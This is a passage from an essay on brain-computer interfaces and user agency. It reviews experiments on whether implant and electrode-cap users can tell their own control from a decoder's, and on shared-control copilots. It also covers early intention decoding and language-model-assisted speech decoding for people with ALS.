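This is compatible with the 0.07%, because the two experiments tested different things. In Caspar and colleagues' studies, the hand moved only when the decoder triggered it. A good decoder made it move when the person wanted and stay still when they didn't, so people could judge their control quite well by watching the hand. Evans and colleagues deliberately broke the connection between control and results, and people still judged their control by the results. Both findings make sense if people judge their control by whether they got what they were trying to get. That method is reliable only when the device gets its results by following the person's intentions.

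Caspar and colleagues also used an indirect measure. People tend to judge the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is, so researchers treat a shortened gap as a sign of agency. In the first study, the average judgement was about the same whether people pressed the key with their own finger or with the robotic hand. The researchers took this as evidence that agency persists without sensations from the muscles. But neither study included a condition in which something else pressed the key, so it is hard to know how much agency the measure was detecting.

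### A practised user with an implant

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a healthy beginner wearing a cap of electrodes. A paralysed person who has used an implant for years has a much clearer signal and a better idea of what the device should do, and might be much harder to fool. Evans and colleagues suggested testing skilled users.

Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, tested one man's sense of agency over movements produced through a brain implant. He had tetraplegia from a spinal injury and had been an expert user of the implant for two years. It recorded from 96 electrodes in his motor cortex. A decoder detected which movement he was attempting, and a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to move his hand. He attempted to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. Once the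 decoder had recognised the attempt, the system produced either that movement or its opposite, and he said whether he had generated it.

He was rarely wrong. When a virtual hand on a screen provided the only informative feedback, he claimed 93.8% of the correct movements and 5.2% of the reversed ones. When he could feel his real hand move but not see it, the figures were 97.5% and 8.8%. A third experiment combined the two and sometimes set them against each other:

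| His real hand | The hand on the screen | Trials on which he said it was him |
|---|---|---|
| Made the movement he attempted | Made the movement he attempted | 100% |
| Made the movement he attempted | Made the opposite movement | 68.9% |
| Made the opposite movement | Made the movement he attempted | 52.2% |
| Made the opposite movement | Made the opposite movement | 7.6% |

The objection is partly right, because this man accepted far fewer reversed movements than the beginners did. But some of that gap comes from the study design. The beginners' decoder was wrong nearly a quarter of the time, so even a reversed cursor went the right way for part of each trial, whereas the implanted man's reversed movements were completely wrong.

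The experiment also never gave him the movement he wanted unless he had produced the signal for it. The random cursor sometimes moved as intended without such a signal, and the sham hand always did. He was good at rejecting the opposite of what he intended, but that doesn't tell us whether he would have noticed a machine making the intended movement without his signal.

The third row of the table suggests that he might not always have noticed. When his hand did the opposite of what he had attempted, he still said it was him 52.2% of the time. Changing only the picture on the screen had raised that figure from 7.6%. Sensations from his hand affected his answers more than vision did, which fits Moore's view that the brain relies on the more dependable source. But many BCI users control a cursor or a synthetic voice and get no sensation from a moving hand.

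Bertoni and colleagues later went back to the trials on which sight and touch disagreed. His answers depended partly on the timing of a rhythm of about eight cycles a second in his motor cortex. He was more likely to say he had caused a movement if the rhythm was at one point in its cycle about a quarter of a second beforehand, and less likely if it was at the opposite point. They found the same pattern when they used his judgement of when a movement happened as an indirect measure of agency, and a related effect in the healthy volunteers.

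This is a problem for a pure version of Wegner's account, because something in the brain was influencing his answer before there was any result to explain. The feeling wasn't arbitrary, though. Serino and colleagues had found that, even when the feedback was the same, the decoder tended to read his intention more accurately on trials where he said he was in control than on those where he said he wasn't. The difference was clear only when his real hand had moved correctly and the hand on the screen had not. The evidence about the rhythm is only a correlation, as Bertoni and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody altered the rhythm to see whether his answers changed.

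Another result from Serino and colleagues is more worrying for designers of such systems. The activity in the man's motor cortex reflected the movement he was attempting until the sleeve moved his hand, but afterwards it looked more like the movement the sleeve had made. When the sleeve did the opposite of what he wanted, the decoder got worse at detecting his real intention and better at detecting the opposite. A device that moves someone's body by mistake could therefore receive signals that seem to confirm the mistake. In this case the man's own report would have been a better guide, because he nearly always knew that a fully reversed movement was wrong.

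### What users say about it

Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, interviewed nine people with physical impairments who had tried a BCI, two of them with implants. The eight who had managed to operate one all felt that they were the agent when they did. One, whom the researchers call Karl, said the high success rate made him feel that he was choosing the options himself. Another, Walter, estimated that his commands worked about 95% of the time. Even when a different command came out, he said, "it was me who was active."

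These answers fit the experiments well, as people judged their agency by whether the device did what they had in mind. The answers can't show whether the users were right, because the interviewers had no record of what each decoder had done. Kögel and colleagues also interviewed only people whose BCIs act on a deliberate mental command, which leaves out implants that advise their users or adjust themselves.

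Users said wrong outputs often surprised them, so they did notice the errors, but they didn't always suspect the machine. Walter got cross with himself for not concentrating. Wolfgang, another user, reasoned that a computer can't misbehave on purpose and concluded that "it is on me," though he later wondered whether the measurement had been poor or the program had needed more time. Someone who mistakes the decoder's errors for their own lapses will be slow to report a fault.

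The two people with implants were more willing to blame the equipment. Neil, who had controlled a robotic arm in more than 50 sessions, said that sometimes "computers are dumb at figuring out what your brains are thinking", though he admitted that being tired didn't help. Nicole, who had done more than 100 sessions, said that when something went wrong it was usually because of the hardware, the software or the training, and that her brain was doing its job. Walter and Wolfgang had each done only three sessions, so people may learn with practice when to distrust a BCI. Four people are too few to establish this, and other differences between the implants and the caps could also explain why the two pairs answered differently.

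Nicole also said that by the second day of training the robotic arm had become her arm, while Neil usually felt that he was using a tool. Both were operating an arm through electrodes in the motor cortex, and we can't tell from their descriptions which of them had more control.

### What the feeling can prove

A user's sincere statement that "I did that" is therefore weak evidence that they did. People have said it about a cursor moving at random, and an expert said it roughly half the time when his hand did the reverse of what he had attempted. A company's report that all its users felt in control would show that the device usually gave them what they wanted. To find out how much of the result came from the users, you would have to interfere with the connection, as these experimenters did, and see whether the result changed.

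Inferring a loss of control from a feeling of estrangement is just as risky. Some people with schizophrenia feel that their movements are not theirs. Moore quotes a patient who watched his fingers pick up a pen and said, "What they do is nothing to do with me," although no outside agent was moving them. The patient with Parkinson's disease who felt alienated from her implant had not lost control of her movements either.

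Missing sensations may have the same effect. *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* (Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who have lost sensation in a limb may feel less agency as a result, and recommends building artificial touch into assistive devices. A slow device can also seem alien even when it does exactly what its user commands. But a long enough delay takes away some real control, because the user can no longer correct a movement in time. Nancy Smith, a BCI user, reported that a piano seemed to play itself, but that feeling alone could not show whether the machine had overruled her.

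A user's feeling of estrangement from a device is still a good reason to investigate. The implanted man disowned more than 90% of the movements that were wrong in every respect, so a user who complains that a device is doing something they didn't intend will often be right. Dismissing such a complaint because the decoder logged a confident match would be a serious mistake, particularly if the device's own movements can alter the signals it reads.

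Premise 3 is therefore true of some interventions and doubtful for others. People usually notice when a device does the opposite of what they are trying to do, as Armando did when his BCI produced "leave". A crude takeover would be hard to hide, at least from someone who is clear about their aim. But people are much worse at noticing where a result came from when it is the one they wanted, so a program could contribute a great deal to a person's successes without their knowing.

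In all of these experiments, the participants knew what they were supposed to do. An arrow pointed left, or a voice told them to open the hand, and they could check the result against the instruction. Someone halfway through a sentence may not have decided how to end it, and would then have much less to check a machine's suggestion against. If stimulation changed what a person wanted, a result that matched the new desire could feel entirely like their own.

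## When a machine infers the intention and acts first

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument for takeover were that an implant can act on brain activity the person has not endorsed, and that this will sometimes determine what the person does. Movement is a good test of both, because a cursor or robotic arm ends up at a specific target, and in an experiment the researchers know which target the person was supposed to reach. A machine can infer the user's goal and move toward it before the user directs it there. It can also detect an intention in the brain and act before the user is aware of it.

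### Sharing one command

In shared control, a decoder estimates what the person is trying to do and a program adds a command of its own. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give a common rule for blending the two:

executed command = (1 − a) × the person's decoded command + a × the program's command

The number a lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person has full control, and at 1 the program does.

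Suppose a woman wants to move a cursor up to a button marked "nurse", but the program infers that she wants "television", which is to the right. Either command alone would move the cursor at 10 cm a second. If the program's share of control, a, is 0.2, the cursor moves up at 8 cm a second and right at 2, about 14 degrees off course. She sees the drift and cancels it by aiming to the left, but this uses some of her speed, so the cursor moves up at only 10 × √(1 − 2a) cm a second.

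| Value of a | Error if she doesn't correct it | How far left she must aim | Upward speed she has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Not at all | 10 cm a second |
| 0.2 | 14 degrees | 14 degrees | 7.7 cm a second |
| 0.4 | 34 degrees | 42 degrees | 4.5 cm a second |
| 0.5 | 45 degrees | 90 degrees | None |
| 0.8 | 76 degrees | She can't cancel the drift | None |

When a reaches 0.5, all her effort goes into resisting the program and the cursor stands still. Above 0.5, the cursor drifts towards "television" whatever she does. If she had not authorised the drift and could not switch the program off, it would be a small takeover.

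The example assumes that the program sticks to its wrong guess. A better program would treat her push to the left as evidence and revise the guess. Farhadi and colleagues also describe systems in which *a* changes from moment to moment, usually rising as the program becomes more confident about the goal. That is sensible if the confidence is justified, but a program that is confident and wrong has the most power when she most needs to overrule it.

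A person can still be in control when a is high. If the program correctly infers that she wants "nurse" and does 80% of the steering, she has still decided where the cursor goes. *Rethinking Brain–Computer Interfaces for Soft Robotic Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, which may do most of the moment-to-moment work while the person chooses the target, approves it and makes occasional corrections. To judge who is in charge, it is more useful to ask what happens when the person and the program disagree than to measure how much of the work each does.

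A program can also overrule someone by leaving out part of what they do. *Copilot-Assisted Second-Thought Framework* (2026) describes software that decodes arm movements from scalp recordings and discards low-confidence points. In a simulation with a robotic arm, this raised the correlation between decoded and actual movements to 0.93 while removing fewer than 20% of the points. Most of the discarded points were probably noise, but a program designed for smooth movements might also discard a hesitation or a sudden change of mind.

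### The UCLA copilot

The best-known test of such a program in a BCI comes from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked with three healthy people and a man paralysed from the waist down. All four wore a cap of electrodes rather than using an implant, and a cap picks up a much weaker and noisier signal than an implant does. The paralysed man steered by trying to move his legs.

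In the first task, participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets around a circle and held it there for half a second. The copilot was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good results. It inferred which target the person was aiming for and helped guide the cursor there. With the copilot, healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast, and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast, according to Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

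The second task used a robotic arm and a camera that located coloured blocks and the crosses where they belonged. In one version, participants had to move a single block to a particular cross:

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
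| Healthy participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer version, they moved four blocks to four crosses in a set order. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the paralysed man took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not do the task without it. Wang and colleagues report that he got 93% of the blocks to the right place. One likely reason he did so much better than in the single-block trials is that those ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, whereas in the longer task he could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

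The participant steered the arm, and whenever it came within 2.54 cm of the centre of a block or a free cross, the copilot automatically picked up or put down a block. In the blending rule, a was 0 while the participant steered and jumped to 1 when the copilot took over. A participant who steered too close to the wrong block would pick it up without having decided to.

The program's choices sometimes caused mistakes too. In four of the paralysed man's seven sequences, the arm acted on a block or cross only if it also scored highest on a measure that combined its distance with the direction of his movement. Because of this, the program once picked up the wrong block, and he lost about five seconds. Twice it failed to release a block over a cross he had reached, which delayed him by about 18 seconds and 11 seconds. Lee and colleagues mention these cases because they lowered his score.

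The researchers did not otherwise score the copilot's wrong guesses separately from the user's errors. A cursor trial was a success only if the person held the target within 24 seconds. If the copilot pulled the cursor towards the wrong target and the person dragged it back, the trial would just take longer. For the block sequences, the researchers counted how many changes would turn the participant's actions into the instructed ones, but that count combined bad steering with unwanted automatic grasps. The recordings are in an open dataset, *Data* (2025), so others could look for the wrong guesses.

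The study is good evidence that a copilot can help someone carry out an assigned task. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when the copilot's action conflicts with what the user wants, because the participants always had a goal that the copilot was built to recognise. Nobody wanted to nudge a block aside or stop halfway. The neurologist Mark Cook warned that in such systems "AI interventions could override or misinterpret user intent", according to Singularity Hub's *An AI Copilot Quadrupled the Performance of This Wearable Brain-Reading Device* (2025). To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to let people choose goals that the copilot was not built to recognise.

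### How much control people want to keep

A newer experiment compared three levels of automation. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) put 30 healthy people in pairs and had them use robots to serve themselves a meal and a drink in a simulated kitchen. At the lowest level, participants drove the robot with their eyes, looked at an object to select it, and imagined a hand movement to choose what to do with it. At the middle level, they looked at a place and the robot drove there by itself. At the highest level, they used imagined movements to choose the food and drink, and the robot did everything else.

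| Level of automation | Successful trials | Ran out of time | Served a wrong item | Average time for successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 of 15 | 10 | 3 | 8 minutes |
| Middle | 12 of 15 | 1 | 2 | 7 minutes |
| Highest | 10 of 15 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 minutes |

The wrong-item column follows from the other figures, since a trial could fail only if the robot served the wrong item or time ran out. With full automation, people were served food or drink they had not been told to order in a third of the trials. The robot followed the decoder's output, but the decoder was only 59% accurate in offline tests, where guessing would have given 50%. The same decoder did less harm when the robot drove itself but people picked objects with their eyes.

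Participants could also cancel a choice by clenching their jaw, which the system detected about 96% of the time. Without this option, the decoder's errors would probably have spoiled many more meals. The clench was a good safeguard because it didn't depend on the brain signal that the system had just misread. But people in the later stages of ALS, who are among those who most need such a robot, may be unable to clench their jaws.

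Most participants preferred full automation. They found it easier and less tiring, though they wanted more feedback and the ability to step in. Their ratings of agency tended to be higher at the middle level of automation than at the highest, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Douglas and colleagues warn against generalizing the results to all automation, because the levels differed in how people chose objects as well as in how much the robot did.

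By contrast, users of one system in earlier research wanted more control even though a more autonomous machine performed better, according to *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (2020). Healthy volunteers serving a pretend meal have little reason to care whether they or the machine moves the plate. Someone who depends on other people for everything might care a great deal, or might be glad to save the effort. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey about household robots, recommends asking physically disabled people how their preferences differ.

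### The piano that played itself

All of these programs act only after the person starts doing something, but Nancy Smith's BCI seemed to act before she did. A car crash in 2008 had left her paralysed from the neck down, and years later she joined a trial led by Richard Andersen. Besides the usual electrodes in her motor cortex, she had a second set in the posterior parietal cortex, which is involved in planning. When she imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, the system played simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". She said it felt as if "the keys just automatically hit themselves".

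Andersen told Scientific American that the system had learned to detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted it. This is an example of premise 1, since the device acted on activity she had not yet had a chance to endorse. But it is a poor example of takeover, because she had decided to play the tune and there is no report that the piano played something else. She may, however, have lost the chance to change her mind about a note at the last moment.

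In *Implicit mechanisms of intention* (2022), Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues on Andersen's team found that early activity in the parietal cortex was enough to drive a BCI before the participant intended to start moving. A decoder that responds as soon as it can will therefore act too early. With a suitable algorithm, the team could bring the device's movements back into line with the participant's awareness of choosing. So acting before awareness is partly a design choice, and engineers can avoid it by making the device wait.

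They may not realise that they need to. In Caltech's *New Insights into the Neuroscience Behind Conscious Awareness of Choice*, Andersen says that current interfaces assume people are aware of an intention when the machine decodes it. This may be roughly true for electrodes in the motor cortex. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a paralysed man whose implant triggered electrical stimulation of his forearm muscles. He watched a dot go round a clock, closed his hand whenever he felt like it, and then said where the dot had been when he first intended to move. On average, activity in his motor cortex rose 14 milliseconds after the moment he reported. Allowing for uncertainty, the two coincided to within about 120 milliseconds.

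People are not very good at timing their own intentions, though. The same man reported his hand movements as happening nearly half a second before they did. On some trials the researchers stopped the hand from moving, and he then placed his intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than on trials when it moved. The device's actions can therefore affect when a person thinks they decided, which makes it hard to say exactly how far ahead of that decision the device acted.

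### Why a predictive signal is not yet a decision

The idea that the brain starts an action before the person decides to act goes back to the physiologist Benjamin Libet. In the early 1980s, he asked people to move whenever they chose and to note the time on a clock when they decided. He also recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage over the motor areas that comes before voluntary movements. It began more than 350 milliseconds before people said they had decided to act, according to *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* (2012). Libet concluded that the brain starts voluntary actions unconsciously, but he thought people could still consciously veto them.

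Later brain scans appeared to predict choices even earlier. In an experiment by Soon and colleagues, activity in two brain regions differed according to which button a person would press, seven to ten seconds before the person was aware of choosing. *Free will debates* (2010) points out that this early activity "can be interpreted in more than one way". The predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A signal that weak might reflect a slight leaning towards one button rather than a decision. If a friend usually orders coffee, you can predict her order quite well before she has decided.

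The readiness potential might not be a sign of a decision. Aaron Schurger and colleagues argued in 2012 that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that people who have no reason to move at any particular moment tend to move when it happens to drift high. Averaging many recordings lined up at the moment of movement then shows a slow build-up, even though nothing was decided when it began. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) describes an experiment by Haggard and Eimer that also counts against a simple reading of Libet. If the readiness potential caused the awareness of deciding, it should have started earlier when people became aware earlier, but it tended to start later. Another signal, which shows which hand is about to move, did start earlier on those trials, so some unconscious preparation may well lead to awareness.

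In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues published the experiment most relevant to brain implants. They trained a BCI to detect people's readiness potentials and tested the veto with a game. Participants earned points by pressing a button before a stop signal appeared, and the computer showed the signal when it detected that they were about to press. People could still cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the stop signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement started. If it came later, they could no longer avoid starting to move.

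The early signal therefore appeared both when the person went on to move and when they stopped themselves. In an ordinary body, the time between the signal and the movement gives people a chance to stop. A prosthetic arm that moved as soon as its decoder detected the signal would remove that chance. It would predict the user's movements correctly most of the time, but it would also carry out some that the user would have cancelled. Agency includes being able to stop what one is doing, so the user would lose some agency, even if only for a third of a second each time.

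The meaning of an early signal can also depend on decisions the person has already made. Aflalo and colleagues argue that the activity they recorded arose because the participant had chosen to take part in the experiment, so it was "fulfilling, not predetermining, choice". Smith's piano playing fits this argument well, because she had agreed to play before the system detected any particular note.

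A brain signal might also relate to someone else's action. Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026) recorded from people with tetraplegia and found that part of the parietal cortex uses a shared code for actions they intend and actions they merely watch. A poorly designed decoder in that region might make a robotic arm reach for a cup because its user was watching a visitor do so. The region seems to respond differently to watched actions depending on whether they matter to the task, which might help a decoder distinguish them from intended ones, but a designer could not assume that it would.

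### Correcting a slip before the user notices

Synchron's unpublished error signal, which appears just before a user becomes aware of a slip, raises the same problem, though acting on this signal is more tempting. Tom Oxley told Scientific American that correcting such mistakes automatically would speed things up. Automatic correction also seems to serve the user's wishes, since the signal comes from their own brain and suggests that they didn't want what they were about to select.

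But the value of the feature depends on how often the detector is wrong, and Synchron has not published its error rates. Suppose a user makes 1,000 selections and 50 of them are slips. A detector that catches 80% of slips will catch 40. If it also gives a false alarm on 10% of the 950 correct selections, it will flag 95 choices the user wanted, so 95 of its 135 interventions would overrule a correct choice. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag only about 10 correct choices, and most of its interventions would catch real slips.

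The program's next action is at least as important. If it only cancels the selection, a false alarm delays the user by a few seconds, because they can select the same thing again. If it selects something else, a false alarm could send a message or start a wheelchair moving. The program would also have to infer what the user wanted instead, and a signal that means "not that one" may not contain that information. A reasonable default would be to let such a system pause or ask, and choose for the user only where the result is easy to undo.

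### Who sets the dial

In Scientific American, Oxley asked whether users might one day switch on a feature that would "act on their behalf without their consent". As with patient X's implant, someone who agrees to switch on a feature may not have agreed to everything it does. A user who turns on error correction, for example, probably hasn't agreed to have real choices reversed because they resemble slips. General consent may be enough if the user can see and undo each correction, but a user who can't see the corrections has no way of finding out that the feature has gone beyond what they agreed to.

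Matt Angle's "interesting dial" between agency and speed is similar to the number a in the blending rule. He wondered whether users would feel that the resulting actions were theirs. The experiments on feelings of control suggest that many will, as long as the result is acceptable. If so, that feeling is a poor guide to how to set the dial. Users would need to see when the program had contributed and to try the same task with less help.

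Oxley expects BCIs to go well beyond correcting slips. He predicts that systems combining brain recordings with other digital data will infer more and more about people's inner lives and could respond to wants the user isn't conscious of. Maryam Shanechi is sceptical, because a decoder is limited by its training data. Present evidence better supports her view. Detecting that a particular person is about to press a button is much easier than detecting an unconscious wish, because the researcher can check the prediction against what the person does. Nobody has an equally good way to label recordings of wishes that people don't know they have.

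Her point is less reassuring about shared control. When the brain signal is poor, the program relies more on assumptions about what people usually want, and designers have good reason to give it more influence. In the UCLA study, the copilot made the biggest difference to the man who managed least without it. So the people a copilot helps most are likely to be those least able to overpower it when it is wrong. A clearer signal from an implant could reduce the problem, but only if designers use it to give control back to the user.

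So far, the machines in these experiments have mostly determined how a movement is carried out, and sometimes which object it reaches. Their mistakes were usually visible, and participants could often reverse them. These are reasons to doubt that current devices take over their users' movements, but they may not hold for a device that acts before its user has time to object.

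## Whose words they are when a language model finishes the sentence

Speech is a harder test of premise 2 than movement, because when a speaker hasn't decided how a sentence will end, there is no intended ending to compare with the machine's output. Speech implants also rely heavily on prediction, because brain signals alone don't yet identify every word.

### How a language model can override the brain signal

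Pat Bennett, a former human resources director, can no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS. In March 2022 a surgeon at Stanford placed four small electrode arrays in speech areas of her brain. Goldman (2023), in *Brain implants, software guide speech-disabled person’s intended words to computer screen*, explains how the system turns her attempts to speak into text. A decoder estimates which of English's 39 phonemes, or units of sound, she is trying to make. A language model then converts the phonemes into words, using statistics on which words tend to follow others. "If some phonemes were wrongly interpreted, it can still take a good guess," said Frank Willett, one of the study's lead scientists.

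Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine the two kinds of evidence. With two candidate words, it says:

final odds = odds from the brain signals × odds from the language model

The odds from the signals compare how well each word would explain the recorded brain activity, while the odds from the language model compare how likely each word is in that context, without using the recording.

Suppose a man with a brain implant tries to say "I'd like some soap." His brain signals favour "soap" over "soup" by 4 to 1, but the language model rates "soup" nine times as likely after "I'd like some". The final odds for "soap" are 4 × 1/9, or 4 to 9, so the decoder gives "soup" a probability of 9/13, about 69%, and prints it. If the signals had favoured "soap" by 20 to 1, the final odds would have been 20 to 9, and the decoder would have given "soap" a probability of about 69% and printed that instead.

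The decoder is working as designed. If people in his position really do ask for soup nine times as often, a decoder that uses this fact will make fewer mistakes overall than one that ignores it. But most of its mistakes will be on unexpected words, so a person needs a clearer brain signal to say something unusual than to say something common.

Designers can weaken the language model's influence. If they take the square root of its odds, 9 to 1 for "soup" becomes 3 to 1, and "soap" wins by 4 to 3. But when he does want soup and a noisy signal favours "soap" by 4 to 1, the system will now choose "soap", an error the full-strength model would have corrected. In a review of the ethical literature, *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024) mention a proposal to adjust the model's influence to each user's preferences.

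Another option is to train the model on the user's own language. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues report that potential users interviewed in earlier research wanted a model that could express their personality, but worried that it might reveal too much. A personal model would be an improvement because it would push the man towards what he usually says rather than what everyone says, but it would still work against him when he changed his mind.

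### Speaking through an implant at home

The best evidence about everyday speech comes from Casey Harrell, who worked in climate advocacy before he lost his voice to ALS. He received four electrode arrays in 2023 in a trial at the University of California, Davis. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed him for nearly two years in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, about a third of conversational speed. For the last 397 days his carers could set up the system without a researcher, and he used it on 364 of those days.

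Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which phonemes he is attempting, and a language model picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen as he tries to speak. When he stops, the software decodes the whole sentence again and a large language model rescores the candidates, so the final version can differ from what he first saw. This usually takes just under two seconds with the newest decoder. He can then correct the text, rate its accuracy and have the computer read it aloud in a voice modelled on his own.

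| System | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's implant at Stanford (2023) | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Fastest speech system in Dohle and colleagues' review | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Harrell, mouthing words silently | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Harrell, trying to voice the words | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |

Typing with an implant can also be accurate. Mass General Brigham describes a system that decodes attempted finger movements on a keyboard and passes the letters through a predictive language model. One participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

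Other teams are trying to produce a voice without first producing text. In November 2026 the Davis researchers reported turning the brain signals of a 46-year-old man with ALS directly into intelligible speech, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). A 58-year-old woman, a trained singer, used the technology to sing a scale. The newspaper gives a delay of 10 milliseconds and word intelligibility of 94%, but the second figure comes from a reanalysis, and outside experts wanted real-time tests. A delay that short leaves a language model no time to wait for the rest of the sentence, and would leave the speaker no time to check a word before other people heard it.

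### What an accuracy figure measures

Researchers usually measure errors with a copy task. The participant tries to say a sentence shown on a screen, and the researchers count the words they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into that sentence. They divide this count by the number of words in the original sentence. A missing "not" counts the same as a missing "the".

The result doesn't show how much of the success came from the language model. When the Stanford team limited both Bennett's test sentences and the language model to 50 words, her error rate was 9.1%, compared with 23.8% for the full vocabulary. The rate was lower because the program had fewer words to choose from, not because the implant recorded her brain any better. To separate the language model's contribution from the implant's, researchers could decode the same recordings with and without the model,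 or have participants copy unpredictable sentences.

A copy task also doesn't test deciding what to say, the part of speaking that matters most for authorship. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant had moved beyond set sentences to choosing her own words, answering open-ended questions and talking to her grandchildren on the phone. Speaking freely like this is a better test of communication than copying sentences, though it is harder to score.

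At home, 53.3% of Harrell's sentences were perfect. They averaged about 11 words, so if 99% of words had been right and the errors had been scattered evenly, about nine in ten sentences would have been perfect. The home figure is lower partly because it includes earlier, less accurate decoders and the silent style of speaking that he found less tiring. He also often ran several sentences together, which gave each combined sentence more chances to contain an error. Even so, Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in his own conversations was not consistently as high as with prompts.

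Only Harrell knew what he had tried to say at home, so he rated the sentences himself. He corrected 12.9% of them and left another 26.1% as mostly correct, which by his standard meant that at least about two thirds of the words were right. Another 7.7% were wrong. He could not make corrections in the early months, but the figures suggest that he often left imperfect sentences uncorrected, as most people would if their listener had understood the point.

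A language model tends to make mistakes fluent, which makes them harder for other people to catch. He marked "thank you and i will have this later" as having one word wrong, but nobody listening would have suspected it. Some errors are still easy to hear. He rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, and a listener might well ask him to repeat it.

The speaker may miss some of them too. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that intentions to speak are often hazy, and that a user might accept a near miss with the thought "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" Harrell had instructions to rate strictly, down to the difference between "cat" and "cats", but he could do that only if he had exact words in mind. The experiments on the sense of agency suggest that people judge their control by whether they got the result they wanted, and here the result may help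 to define what they wanted. The researchers also trained later decoders on sentences he had marked as correct, so if he accepted a near miss, those decoders could learn to treat his signals for one wording as evidence for another.

None of this amounts to a takeover of Harrell's speech. Premise 2 is true of single words, because the language model sometimes picks one he didn't intend, but he can see and change it. He usually makes corrections with an eye tracker, so a decoder that has misread his brain can't also block the correction. People who can't use eye trackers would have less protection, and van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that this includes a significant portion of people with late-stage ALS.

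How accurate speech decoding needs to be also depends on the purpose of the conversation. The review cites a view that decoding becomes usable once fewer than 30% of words are wrong. That may be accurate enough for asking someone to open a window, but not nearly enough for refusing life-sustaining treatment. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest a fast setting for everyday exchanges and a slower, more controlled one for decisions such as medical consent. A doctor can also ask the same question in several ways. But once the patient has repeatedly confirmed an answer, the doctor should accept it, or the patient's words will count for less than anyone else's.

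### From decoding to drafting

Harrell's decoder is designed to recover the words he is attempting to say. However much the language model contributes, there is a right answer, and he knows roughly what it is. When a chatbot drafts a reply, there is no attempted sentence to compare the draft with, so a decoding error rate can't measure whether the draft suits the user.

The clearest example of drafting through an implant is the Neuralink volunteer who converses with Grok's help. Information theory gives a rough comparison of his contribution with the chatbot's. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a program offers four drafts that are equally likely to be chosen, the user supplies 2 bits by picking one. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per character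 for a reader who knows what came before. A 60-character reply therefore carries about 60 bits, of which the user has supplied about a thirtieth.

The estimate is crude. The figure of 60 bits is probably too high, because the other person's question makes the reply more predictable. The figure of 2 bits may also be too high. If he takes the first draft 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other three, each choice carries only about 0.6 bits on average. He would supply more if he typed a few words of guidance first. "No, too tired" is 13 characters, and it would determine most of what matters in the reply.

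His authority over the message isn't limited to a thirtieth, because authority depends on whether a person could have sent a different message, or none. Bits measure only how much of the wording came through the person. A head of state who signs or vetoes a bill supplies one bit, which decides whether hundreds of pages become law. In the copy task, by contrast, Bennett's brain signals supplied much of the information in the output, but she composed none of the thousands of prompted sentences she attempted, such as "I left right in the middle of it".

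That depends partly on which drafts the model offers. Suppose a friend invites him to a party and all four drafts accept, in four different tones. He can choose freely among them, but to decline the invitation he has to reject them all and write his own reply. A 60-character reply, about 12 words, would take 13 seconds at Harrell's 56 words a minute. At the 6.3 words a minute he managed with his old head-controlled mouse, it would take nearly two minutes, and by then the conversation would have moved on. A fast decoder therefore protects a user's authority even when he prefers to use drafts, because he can quickly write his own reply when none of them is right.

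van Stuijvenberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control that help to explain the difference. Executory control is control over whether something is said and what it is. Guidance control is the ability to steer how it comes out while saying it. Someone who approves a finished draft has the first and very little of the second. Ordinary speakers have both, and often use the second to work out what they think. The review also describes an awkward trade-off: steering speech continuously requires very fast decoding, which may require more prediction by the program, and so may take the words further from what the user intended.

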